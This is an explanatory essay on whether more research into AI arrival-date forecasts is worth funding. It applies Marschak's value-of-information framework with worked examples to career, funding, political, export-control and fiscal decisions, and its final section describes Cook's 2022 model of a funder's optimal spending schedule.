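# The Value of Further Research on AI Timelines

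## What timeline forecasts are and how information is valued

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will transform the world. Charitable funders, governments, AI companies and people choosing a career all use them, because a plan that takes ten years to produce results is a poor choice if the technology arrives in three. Researchers have made such estimates for years using surveys, forecasting platforms and mathematical models, but well-informed people still disagree by decades. More research might reduce the disagreement, but it would use money and skilled people that could do something else, so the case for it depends on how much other decisions would improve if the estimates did. Economists and statisticians have a standard method for calculating this, which applies to AI timelines with little change.

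### A timeline is a distribution

To forecasters, an AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability or effect. Some of the probability falls on next year, some on the year after, and some on dates much further away than anyone plans for. In conversation, people usually give a timeline as a single year, as in "AGI by 2030".

The level of AI a forecast refers to matters as much as its dates. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Transformative AI means AI with effects large enough to change civilisation, such as doubling the rate of scientific progress. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists in a laboratory,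 when products come to use it widely, and when its effects on jobs or security become measurable. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. The wording of a question can matter just as much. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour, though many readers would take those for the same question.

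Even when the milestone is fixed, the shape of a forecast's distribution takes some care to read. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives two examples. One is the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among people who expect powerful AI soon. His milestone is an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considered 2028 the most likely single year for it to arrive, yet gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, so he thought it about as likely to come before that year as after. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

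The peak comes before the median because the distribution has a long right-hand tail. AI cannot arrive earlier than now, but it can arrive very late, and although each late year is unlikely, their combined probability is substantial. Ord also divided the same distribution by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

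Ord's own distribution is broader. He forecast AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend, and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, eight years later than Kokotajlo's, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. The different milestones may explain part of the gap between the medians. Neither man could sensibly plan for a single date, since Ord still put about a one in five chance on transformative AI within five years and Kokotajlo still put a tenth of his probability more than 25 years away.

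Ord also had a practical objection to single numbers. He thought that if Kokotajlo summed up his view as "four years", almost everyone would hear "between three and five years" and would call the forecast a failure when that time passed without the predicted event. He was equally critical of the opposite error, in which an official hears that the range is wide and picks whichever date in it is convenient. He compared that official to a mayor who learns that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't.

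Forecasters also revise their distributions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, reports that his median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, then moved his median for a narrower milestone, the automation of coding, earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later that year Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, summarising an interview with him, gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research and development. Ord's views changed less. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he still argued for broad timelines and thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

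### How researchers produce the estimates

Many of the published dates come from surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models. Surveys ask AI researchers or other experts for probabilities. In the best-known series, run by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer panel that also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from many volunteers and score them for accuracy. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, using criteria less demanding than many definitions of AGI.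 Compute models project when developers will have enough computing power to reach some reference amount, such as an estimate of the computation a human brain performs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model put the median around 2050, and analysts who used newer trends in such models got dates around 2030.

Trend extrapolation takes a quantity that has grown steadily and extends the trend to a threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They use it to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months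 for uplift minus one. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

The doubling time is the weak point of the forecast. The same three forecasters used staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic to derive a figure closer to three and a half months, which brings the milestone forward to late 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought the trend was slower. A study that measured uplift properly could shift the estimate by half a year in either direction, and timeline research often takes this form.

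Since August, the group has made its forecasts conditional, meaning that they give probabilities on the assumption that something else holds. Here the assumption is that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. A city planner or a foundation that wants to know when AI will actually arrive has to account for how likely a slowdown is before using the published date.

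Even if one of these methods narrows the range and produces a very accurate forecast, it may not be worth paying for, because the value of a forecast depends on how much it improves decisions.

### What a piece of information is worth

Engineers had a measure of information based only on probability: the less likely a message, the more information it carries. *Economics of Information Systems*, by the economist Jacob Marschak (1969), quotes the decision analyst Ronald Howard on what is wrong with using that measure to guide choices. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for dinner are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information, but you would pay more for advance warning of the loss.

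Marschak instead valued information by its benefit to the person who has to choose. He called the choice of an information source a "meta-decision", a decision about what to know before making the main decision. A foundation considering whether to pay for a timeline study faces a meta-decision of this kind.

Let *s* stand for a possible state of the world, such as "AI arrives soon", with probability *p(s)*. Let *a* stand for an action open to the decision-maker, and *u(a, s)* for how well things go if they take that action and the world turns out that way. Someone who has to choose now can do no better than to pick the action with the highest average payoff:

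V(now) = max over *a* of Σ *p(s)* · *u(a, s)*

The sum Σ runs over all the states. Now suppose an oracle will reveal the true state before the choice. The decision-maker picks the best action for each state, and the average of those best payoffs is

V(perfect) = Σ *p(s)* · [max over *a* of *u(a, s)*]

The value of perfect information is V(perfect) − V(now). The two terms differ only in the order of averaging and maximising. To calculate V(now), you average each action's value across the states and then choose the action with the highest average. To calculate V(perfect), you choose the best action in each state and then average the resulting values.

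Real research gives a signal *y*, which is informative but can be wrong. After seeing it the decision-maker updates the probabilities from *p(s)* to *p(s | y)*, the probability of the state given the signal, and chooses with those:

V(signal) = Σ *p(y)* · [max over *a* of Σ *p(s | y)* · *u(a, s)*]

The outer sum runs over the possible signals and the inner one over the states. The value of the signal is V(signal) − V(now), before anyone subtracts what the signal cost. (Marschak himself uses "information value" for the whole of V(signal) and compares it with the value of having no information. The gain is the same.)

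A signal can never have negative value to someone who reads it correctly and chooses freely, because they can ignore it. Nor can it be worth more than perfect information. Marschak proved this by treating imperfect evidence as a "garbled" version of the truth, a true report that some random process has scrambled, and showing that garbling cannot raise a report's value. The value of perfect information is therefore the most anyone should pay for research on a question, and it is often much easier to calculate than the value of a particular study.

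Evidence that cannot change a choice has no decision value. Suppose the same action is best whatever the signal turns out to be. The updated probabilities, averaged over the possible signals, equal the original probabilities, so the action's average payoff is unchanged and the gain is zero. Marschak called such inquiries "useless" and distinguished them from inquiries that contain no information. A study can be accurate, surprising and worth publishing, and can move everyone's estimate by years, but still be useless in this sense to a particular decision-maker.

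This way of valuing information leaves out curiosity and the use of a forecast to persuade other people to take a subject seriously. A study can be valuable for either reason without changing its reader's choice. But the gain from persuasion comes through someone else's decision, so the same test applies to that decision.

### Two plans and an uncertain date

An example with made-up numbers shows how the pieces fit. AI arrives either soon, with probability 40%, or late, with probability 60%. An organisation can follow one of two plans. Fast puts everything into work that pays off within a couple of years. Slow trains people and builds institutions. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of good done:

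| | AI arrives soon (40%) | AI arrives late (60%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Slow | 2 | 12 | 8.0 |

Fast averages 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, and Slow averages 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.0. With no further information, the organisation should choose Slow for its slightly higher average, though there is a 40% chance that it will end up with 2 when it could have had 10.

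Suppose an oracle could tell the organisation whether AI will arrive soon or late before it chooses a plan. The organisation would pick Fast if AI will arrive soon and get 10, or Slow if it will arrive late and get 12. The expected value would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 12 = 11.2, so perfect information is worth 11.2 − 8.0 = 3.2. This is large relative to the best plan's value of 8, and far larger than the 0.4 difference between the two plans, which people sometimes mistake for the stakes. The entire gain comes from the 40% chance that AI will arrive soon, in which case the organisation gains 8 by switching from Slow to Fast.

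The next example is a study that finds AI is coming either "soon" or "late". It has a 75% chance of being right, whichever is true.

A "soon" result can occur because AI is coming soon and the study is right, with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, or because AI is coming late and the study is wrong, with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The total probability of a "soon" result is 0.45, so the probability that AI is coming soon given that result is 0.30 / 0.45, or two thirds. At that probability, Fast averages 8.67 and Slow averages 5.33, so the organisation switches to Fast.

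A "late" reading that is mistaken has probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and one that is correct has probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the total probability of a "late" reading is 0.55. After such a reading, the chance that AI is coming soon drops to 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%. Slow then averages 10.18 and Fast 6.73, so the organisation still chooses Slow.

Averaged over the two readings, the payoff is 0.45 × 8.67 + 0.55 × 10.18 = 9.5. The study, which is right three times in four, is therefore worth 9.5 − 8.0 = 1.5, a little under half the value of the oracle. All of the gain comes from the reading "soon", because a reading of "late" leaves the existing plan unchanged.

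The same steps for other levels of accuracy give this:

| Study is right | Chance of "soon" after a reading of "soon" | Chance of "soon" after a reading of "late" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | 31% | 0.48 |
| 75% | 67% | 18% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 86% | 7% | 2.52 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 3.2 |

Some accuracies between the 50% and 60% rows make the study informative but worth nothing, because neither result would change the best plan. Fast and Slow have equal averages when the chance of "soon" is 3/7, or about 43%. This is the switch point, the probability at which the best choice changes from one plan to the other. The organisation starts at 40%. If a study that is right 52% of the time reads "soon", the organisation should raise its estimate to just under 42%, but Slow still has the higher average. A reading of "soon" moves the estimate past the switch point only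 when the study's accuracy is above about 53%.

For a choice between two actions Marschak derived a formula that gives the same results in one step. Call the loss from having followed the wrong plan the regret: 10 − 2 = 8 if AI arrives soon, and 12 − 6 = 6 if it arrives late. Weight each by its probability to get 3.2 and 3.6. The smaller number is the value of perfect information. A study that is right with probability *q* in either case is worth

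3.2 − (3.2 + 3.6) × (1 − *q*)

as long as that is above zero, and nothing otherwise. The expression reaches zero at *q* = 3.6 / 6.8, which is the 53%. Each percentage point of accuracy beyond that adds 0.068, at a steady rate, up to the ceiling.

The formula also gives separate weights to the two kinds of error, 3.2 for missing an early arrival and 3.6 for a false alarm. So a study that correctly identifies 60% of early arrivals and 90% of late ones is worth 1.56, and one with those accuracies reversed is worth 1.44. The difference is small here but could be large with other numbers. A funder for whom an early surprise would be ruinous should want a study that rarely misses an early arrival, even if it often gives false alarms.

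Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare show the same thing in a graph. In this example, the graph plots the payoff of each plan against the probability that AI arrives soon. Slow is a falling line and Fast is a rising one, so the best available payoff, which is the higher of the two, forms a V with its corner at the switch point. In the 75% case, a study splits the starting estimate of 40% into two possible new estimates, 67% and 18%. A straight line joins the points on the V above those two estimates, and the value of the study is the height of that line above the V at 40%. If both new estimates fall on the same arm of the V, the line runs along that arm and the study's value is zero.

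### What changes the answer

Small changes to the example can reduce a study's value to zero. Suppose the organisation had started with a 10% chance of "soon" and kept the same payoffs. Slow would average 11.0, perfect information would be worth only 0.8, and a study would have to be right more than 87% of the time to be worth anything. The study that was worth 1.5 would be worth nothing, because a reading of "soon" would raise the estimate only to 25%, well short of the switch point. People who already feel fairly sure of the date, in either direction, have less to gain from research than people near the switch point, and they need better research to gain anything.

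Or suppose the organisation found a third plan that was worth 10 if AI came soon and 12 if it came late. The oracle would then be worth nothing, however unsure anyone was about the date. No real plan is likely to be quite so good, but even one worth 9 and 11 would lower the most a forecast could be worth from 3.2, under the original two plans, to 1.0. Better plans are therefore partly a substitute for better forecasts, and much of the case against timeline research rests on the claim that good all-purpose plans already exist.

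The all-or-nothing choice between Fast and Slow is also artificial, because a large funder can split its money. Marschak considered a farmer who divides land between a crop that does well in wet weather and one that does well in dry weather, with each extra acre of either crop adding less than the one before. The best division shifts a little with every change in the forecast. He conjectured that with two possible kinds of weather and smooth choices like this, only inquiries that provide no information are useless. The range below 53% where evidence has no value would then disappear. Weak evidence would still add very little, because moving a few acres from one crop to the other hardly changes the harvest when the division is already close to the best one.

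The calculation also assumes, as Marschak's formulas do, that deciding is free, immediate and unconstrained, which he thought too strong to describe actual practice. If the organisation reads the 75% study correctly but its board refuses to leave Slow half the times the reading is "soon", the study's value falls from 1.5 to 0.75. If the study arrives after Fast would have had to begin, its value falls to zero. Marschak pointed out that statisticians of his day mostly ignored such delays, but he added that a detailed survey two years old can be worth more than a cruder one made on the day of the decision.

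If each study cost 1 unit, the one that is right 60% of the time would produce a net loss of 0.52 units, while the 75% and 90% studies would produce net gains of 0.5 and 1.52. An organisation with these payoffs should therefore turn down the 60% study at that price, and should turn down any study that costs more than 3.2 units, however accurate it is.

Further research on AI timelines is therefore worthwhile only if four conditions hold: some decision depends on the date, the research produces evidence strong enough to change that decision, the decision-maker acts on the evidence, and the benefit exceeds the money and effort spent. Supporters of more research believe that expensive and hard-to-reverse choices depend on when AI arrives, and that better evidence can still shift the odds enough to change them. Sceptics believe that sensible actions are much the same across the plausible dates,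 that where they do differ the evidence will stay too weak to settle the choice in time, and that the same people would do more good working directly on the problems AI poses.

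## Which decisions depend on the date

Research on timelines will not make anyone certain that AI will arrive next year or that it won't arrive for a century, though either certainty would change almost any plan. A good study might move someone's probability of AI arriving by a given date from 80% to 65%, and many decisions that seem to depend on the date are the same at both figures. To find the ones that differ, it helps to work out the probability at which each decision would change and see how close well-informed people's estimates already are to it.

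### Doctorates and other slow investments

Take someone choosing between a doctorate and a job in AI safety that starts now. Let the job be worth 1 whenever AI arrives. The doctorate multiplies the person's later impact by *k*, but is worth nothing if AI arrives before they finish. If *p* is the chance of finishing in time, the doctorate averages *p* × *k*, and it is the better choice when

*p* > 1/*k*

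With *k* = 3, the switch point is a 33% chance of finishing in time. If new research cuts that chance from 80% to 65%, the doctorate's expected value drops from 2.4 to 1.95. The job is still worth only 1, so the student has no reason to switch.

How close people are to the 33% threshold depends on whose forecast they trust. Ord gives a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, which leaves an 80% chance of finishing a five-year degree before it arrives. Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord's Forethought essay splits by presidential term, puts 63% on the current term and the next. On that forecast, a student who started in 2026 and planned to finish at the end of 2032 would have about a 37% chance of finishing in time. Fairly modest evidence could change that student's mind, while someone who trusts Ord would need much more.

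The multiplier could be much larger than 3. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, commented on *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), a post by Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US. He argued that people can get about ten times the leverage by investing in their own careers or by building organisations and movements, and that this can easily offset the chance of being too late. At *k* = 10 the switch point is 10%, so someone would have to be more than 90% sure that AI would arrive first to reject such a project. Kokotajlo assigned 24% to the years after January 2037, so even a ten-year project would meet the threshold on his numbers.

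Todd was describing what is possible, though, and he gave no measurement to support the figure. An ordinary doctorate may have a multiplier of 2 or 4, which would put the switch point at 50% or 25%. An applicant who is unsure which multiplier applies would probably learn more by asking what the programme's graduates went on to do than by reading another timeline study.

The formula also leaves out considerations for and against a doctorate. Doctoral students publish research, so their years of study aren't wasted if AI arrives before they graduate. Elmore, who organised students while at Harvard, complains that people who ask her for career advice treat a doctorate as obviously ruled out, as if they could achieve nothing before graduating. Work finished after AI arrives may have some value too. But graduates need time to use what they learned, and a job also builds skills.

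A bigger correction is that immediate work may be worth more if AI comes early, when few people are working on the problem. Let it be worth *m* in that case, against 1 if AI comes late, and let *r* be the worth of whatever the student gets done before an early arrival. The doctorate then wins when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > (*m* − *r*)/(*k* − 1)

When *m* = 1 and *r* = 0, the switch point is again 1/*k*, which is 33% for *k* = 3. Raising *r* to 0.5 lowers it to 20%. If *m* is 4 and *r* is 0, it rises to 67%, so the study that moved the chance from 80% to 65% now reverses the decision.

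It is hard to say whether *m* could be that high. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares a world where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 with one where that takes until 2035. They estimated that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 world, mainly because an early transition carries a greater risk that a handful of people seize control. Early work therefore has to reduce the risk of takeover by 30% to 50% more to break even, and by five or six times as much to reach *m* = 4. MacAskill and Taylor thought that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately might plausibly do better than break even. Someone who is still deciding whether to train is not in that group. They also warned that had they made the estimates on a different day,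 the 2027 world could easily have come out ahead.

Oscar Delaney also says in *What timelines to act on* that the answer varies with the person. People who already work at leading AI companies or in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence later, which lowers *m* for them.

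Treating a forecast as a deadline is a common career mistake that can be fixed without new research. Fortune reported that Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, advised against doctorates because he expected even the application of AI to robotics to be solved by the time students finished. Elmore has seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse.

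Ord's reasoning about writing another book is better. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so on his forecast it keeps 80% of its value. He should drop it only if the next-best use of his time is worth more than 80% of the book's full value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI. So many people should change their plans, though a lot of them could learn this from existing forecasts.

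### Spending that scales with the odds

Budgets can be adjusted by small amounts, unlike the decision to do a doctorate. Miles Brundage, then working on policy at OpenAI, had argued that most sensible actions are the same across the plausible dates. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that very expensive interventions are an exception. Some could use up nearly all of the effective altruism movement's money, and their value depends directly on the chance of powerful AI within a given period. If that chance doubles, so does the chance that anyone gets to use the result, and a funder can justify paying twice as much. Shulman's examples were AI companies and research, chip production and American political spending, which he thought could absorb billions of dollars a year, or tens of billions for AI companies and chips.

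A rough calculation shows how much a wrong probability can cost a funder. Suppose each doubling of a budget adds the same benefit, so that the best budget is proportional to the probability, as in Shulman's rule. A funder who should spend $1 billion but spends half that, because their probability estimate is half what it should be, loses the equivalent of about $190 million. The loss shrinks faster than the error does. If the estimate is only a fifth too low, the loss is about $23 million, though that would still pay for a lot of forecasting.

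Brundage agreed that funding a preferred AI company was more sensitive to timelines than the policy work he had in mind, and said he would probably list it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote his argument. But he didn't think it was as sensitive as it looked, because such a company could still shape norms and public attitudes if AI took longer. He thought that if funding it was a bad idea, the reason would probably be something other than the date, such as speeding up a race. He was also inclined to see most projects on that scale more as attempts to change when AI arrives than as bets on a particular date.

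Shulman argued that AI timelines also affect the value of technologies outside AI. If someone's median estimate for AGI is 20 years away, a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important to them as it would otherwise be, because AGI will probably arrive first. Funders who weigh biosecurity against AI safety face this problem, since some protective technologies take a long time to develop.

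The discount depends heavily on how long the project takes. The figures here assume that the yearly chance of AI arriving is constant and that a project is worth nothing if AI arrives before it matures. The 30-year technology keeps 35% of its value if the median is 20 years away and 59% if it is 40 years away. For a five-year project, the same change raises the figure only from 84% to 92%. Refining the median from 20 years to 23 would raise the 30-year technology's figure from 35% to about 40%, which would change the funding decision only if the technology was already close to the funding line. The assumption that a project becomes worthless is harsh, since a vaccine or a clean source of energy could still be useful after AI arrives.

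### Politics and the presidential calendar

Elmore thinks a good intervention should still make sense when the forecast changes, and argues that people whose strategy changes with every update should find a more robust one. She campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI, which she thinks is the right thing to ask for across a wide range of scenarios.

Two days later a commenter, tlevin, replied with a list of questions that narrower estimates would help to settle. tlevin asked whether the current American administration will make the most important decisions about transformative AI, whether the people who make them will remember what anyone said in 2025, and whether the decisions are so close that going to graduate school means missing them. The list also covered when philanthropists should spend their money and whether the most transformative systems will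 be technically similar to today's.

The question about the administration has an unusually clear cutoff, because the presidential term ends on a fixed day in January 2029. Another commenter, OscarD, applied the question to people who want to specialise in influencing one party. The more likely they think transformative AI is before that day, the more they should lean towards Republicans, who hold the presidency now. Democrats have roughly an even chance of holding it afterwards.

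The published forecasts differ enough to change some of these choices. Suppose work with a party is useful only if that party holds the presidency when the big decisions come. With Kokotajlo's figure of 28% for the current term and even odds after that, the chance that a Republican is then in office is 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5, or 64%. Ord gave about 10% to the first three years, which lowers the chance to 55%. Someone who would be equally effective with either party should choose Republicans on both forecasts. But someone who would be one and a half times as effective with Democrats should switch to Republicans only if the chance of transformative AI this term is above 20%, which it is on Kokotajlo's forecast but not on Ord's. Delaney suggests that the Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules. If so, the threshold for switching is higher than 20%.

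MacAskill and Taylor think that supporting candidates for state or junior national office is more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than if it arrives sooner, because the candidates would have time to reach higher office. They think the same of outreach to school and college students. An eight-year difference in the arrival date could settle either choice, though a two-year difference rarely would.

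The policies to ask politicians for seem to depend much less on the date. David Manheim, commenting on Elmore's post, wrote that if the world is facing 90% unemployment or a threat to its existence, it needs the same policies whether that is five or seven years away, though he accepted that the political differences were important.

Even the demand for a pause may depend on the date more than Elmore allows. David Kristoffersson raised an argument with her that he credited to Shulman: campaigners who push too early might spoil their chance of a pause when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore replied that trying to time it was too clever by half, and that campaigning builds political capital instead of using it up. If she is right about political capital, campaigners can ignore the date, but if campaigning does use it up, the timing of the critical period matters a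 lot. Evidence from past campaigns would help resolve this disagreement more than a better estimate of when AI arrives.

### Research that assumes today's systems

Much technical safety research studies large language models, and tlevin argued that its value depends on whether transformative AI resembles them. Ord notes that neither large language models nor transformers, the design behind them, existed nine years before he wrote. AI that arrives in 2028 would probably work much like current systems, but by 2035 there would have been time for another change as large. MacAskill and Taylor therefore consider detailed plans based on existing techniques most valuable if AI comes soon.

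If, hypothetically, research on current systems is worth 10 when the design lasts and 2 when it doesn't, and more general theory is worth 5 either way, research on current systems is the better choice only when the design has more than a 37.5% chance of lasting. Moving the expected arrival from 2028 to 2030 would probably not bring a research director's estimate near that figure, but moving it to 2035 might. A direct estimate of how long the design will last would be more useful to the director than a date, because a slow decade in which nobody replaced the transformer would leave research on current systems as useful as a quick arrival would.

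### Chips, data centres and public budgets

ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from a law and economics research centre, calls the timeline for transformative AI the most crucial factor in choosing American policy on limiting advanced chip sales to China. If such AI arrives within two or three years, withholding chips limits how much of it China can run during the years that matter. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will have cost American companies sales and encouraged a rival.

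Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) uses the same reasoning to support the December 2025 decision to license sales of H200s, an advanced Nvidia chip. Its premise was that AI progress had stalled, and events since February have made that premise out of date. But the argument that the right policy depends on the date doesn't need that premise. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman also wrote that much depends on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, and they wanted tighter controls if it is.

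The strength of this case for timeline research depends on how precise the research can be. The ICLE brief contrasts two or three years with ten or more, but gives no clear advice for the range in between, where much of the probability in current forecasts lies. A study that moved the median from five years to seven would therefore do little to help officials decide what to do.

Other evidence makes the choice less dependent on the date. According to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the H200 sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but do not achieve the long-term aim of keeping China on American chips. If so, the case for the sales is weaker even if AI is far off. The ICLE brief describes a third option, favoured by the analyst Ben Thompson, which is to drop the limits on finished chips and tighten those on the machines that make them. CSIS's *Securing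 the AGI Laurel* warns against short-termism in this competition because the timeline is so uncertain.

A single year can matter to companies that buy computing power. Data centres take one to two years to build or reserve, so companies must commit the money before the revenue exists. Fortune (2026) reported how Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, weighs this risk. Anthropic's revenue stood near $10 billion and had been growing about tenfold a year, so two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing power and took in only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Revenue would reach only $250 billion in those two years if it grew fivefold a year, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth started a year late. He therefore wouldn't buy on that scale, even though part of him wondered whether the growth would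 continue.

A better AGI forecast would have done little for Amodei, because the uncertainty that could bankrupt Anthropic was about its sales a year or two ahead. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% confident of reaching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. The Decoder reported that he also thought money could take years to start flowing from such a breakthrough.

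Companies can also share the risk of getting the year wrong. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, and lenders provided much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue jumped. The chipmaker Broadcom conditionally backed much of the debt for computing systems in case Anthropic stopped paying, and Google did something similar for the data centres. Lenders with that kind of backing don't need to be as sure of the date.

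Public budgets change more slowly. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) works through four scenarios for the American economy over 30 years. In the mildest, AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. Federal debt after 30 years is then lower than projected by 39% of GDP, which offsets roughly half of its projected rise from 101% to 175% of GDP. The gain builds gradually, with GDP 5% higher after ten years and 16% higher after thirty, so a start two years earlier or later would change the totals, but debt would still rise.

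Dynan and colleagues worried about the speed of job losses. If demand for a skill fades slowly, some workers retire and new ones train for something else. If it collapses, many people lose their jobs at once and governments have to support them. In the harshest scenario, AI displaces 6% of workers over the period. The three economists call that pace moderate and expected faster change to be more disruptive. To plan its support, a government needs to know how quickly the losses will come once they begin, which it can't infer from an arrival date for AGI. The date also wouldn't settle whether to save or spend more in advance. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* treats even the direction of AI's effects on revenue and spending as uncertain.

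The table gives a judgement on each decision. "A few years' precision" means knowing the date to within two or three years.

| Decision | Difference in dates that matters | Would a few years' precision change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start a doctorate that triples later impact | Whether the chance of finishing in time is above or below 33% | Rarely, unless the person already expects AI within about six years |
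| Build a career or organisation for ten times the leverage | Whether the chance of finishing in time is above or below 10% | Almost never |
| Fund a very large project that pays off only if AI comes early | Any change in the chance of early AI | Yes, it changes the size of the budget |
| Develop a technology that takes 30 years | A median of 20 years against one of 40 | Only for projects near the funding line |
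| Choose which American party to work with | Before or after January 2029 | Yes, for people who are moderately better with Democrats |
| Support junior candidates or student outreach | About 2027 against 2035 or later | Seldom |
| Choose which AI policies to ask for | Much more than five years against seven | Seldom, unless asking early weakens a later request |
| Study the safety of current systems | Before or after a change in the basic design of AI | Seldom, and a forecast of the design would help more |
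| Limit chip sales to China | Two or three years against ten or more | Only if it rules out one end of the range |
| Order data centres | One year, in the growth of revenue | Yes, but the forecast has to be of revenue |
| Plan public budgets and support for workers | Fast against slow job losses | Little, because the speed matters more than the starting date |

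## A model of what better timelines are worth to a funder

A funder with a few billion dollars for AI safety has to decide how much to spend each year. Money left unspent when AGI arrives may be useless, but money spent years too early could have grown first and paid for better-informed work. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimated how much a funder would gain by spending according to the right forecast. It was an early attempt to quantify the value of timeline research, and several of its inputs are now badly out of date.

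### How the model scores a spending schedule

Tristan Cook extended a model that he had published two months earlier with a colleague. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can buy research, which covers technical knowledge and the people who have it, or influence over the companies building AI. The rest stays invested. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the stock of research changes like this:

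yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × (research so far)

The exponent means that doubling a year's spending buys only 23% more research, so the same money buys more if it is spread over many years. The second term reflects that research loses 3% of its value each year as the field moves on. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of under three years, and gets more expensive as other people compete for it. Invested money grows by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%.

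Research and influence together make up the community's preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at time *t*, written Q(*t*), rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A spending schedule S then gets the score

U(S) = ∫ Q(*t*) · *f*(*t*) · e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

where *f*(*t*) is the AI timeline, the probability density for AGI arriving at *t*. The last factor is a discount of 2% a year, mainly for the chance that some other catastrophe makes the work pointless. Cook calls U utility, but it is simply the discounted probability of success, so a score of 0.2 means roughly a one in five chance that AGI goes well.

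The best spending schedule depends heavily on the timeline. In the "medium difficulty" case, AGI would have a 10% chance of going well if it arrived immediately. Cook and Corlouer's funder should in this case spend about 30% of the fund each year until 2030 if the median arrival date is 2030, but only about 12% a year if it is 2040.

### Two forecasts and the cost of following the wrong one

Cook's extension used two forecasts. Forecast A has a median of 2027, with half its probability between 2025 and 2030. Forecast B, which he took from the Metaculus community, has a median of 2039, with half its probability between 2030 and 2060. A funder who gives A probability *p* and B probability 1 − *p* plans for a blend of the two. When *p* is 50%, the blend has a median of 2030.

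Let S_p be the best schedule for a funder with credence *p* in A. If the funder thinks further and moves to a new credence *p′*, Cook measures the benefit by comparing

U(S_p′ | *p′*) with U(S_p | *p′*)

Both scores use the new credence. One is for the schedule the funder would now choose, and the other is for the schedule they would have followed without the extra thought.

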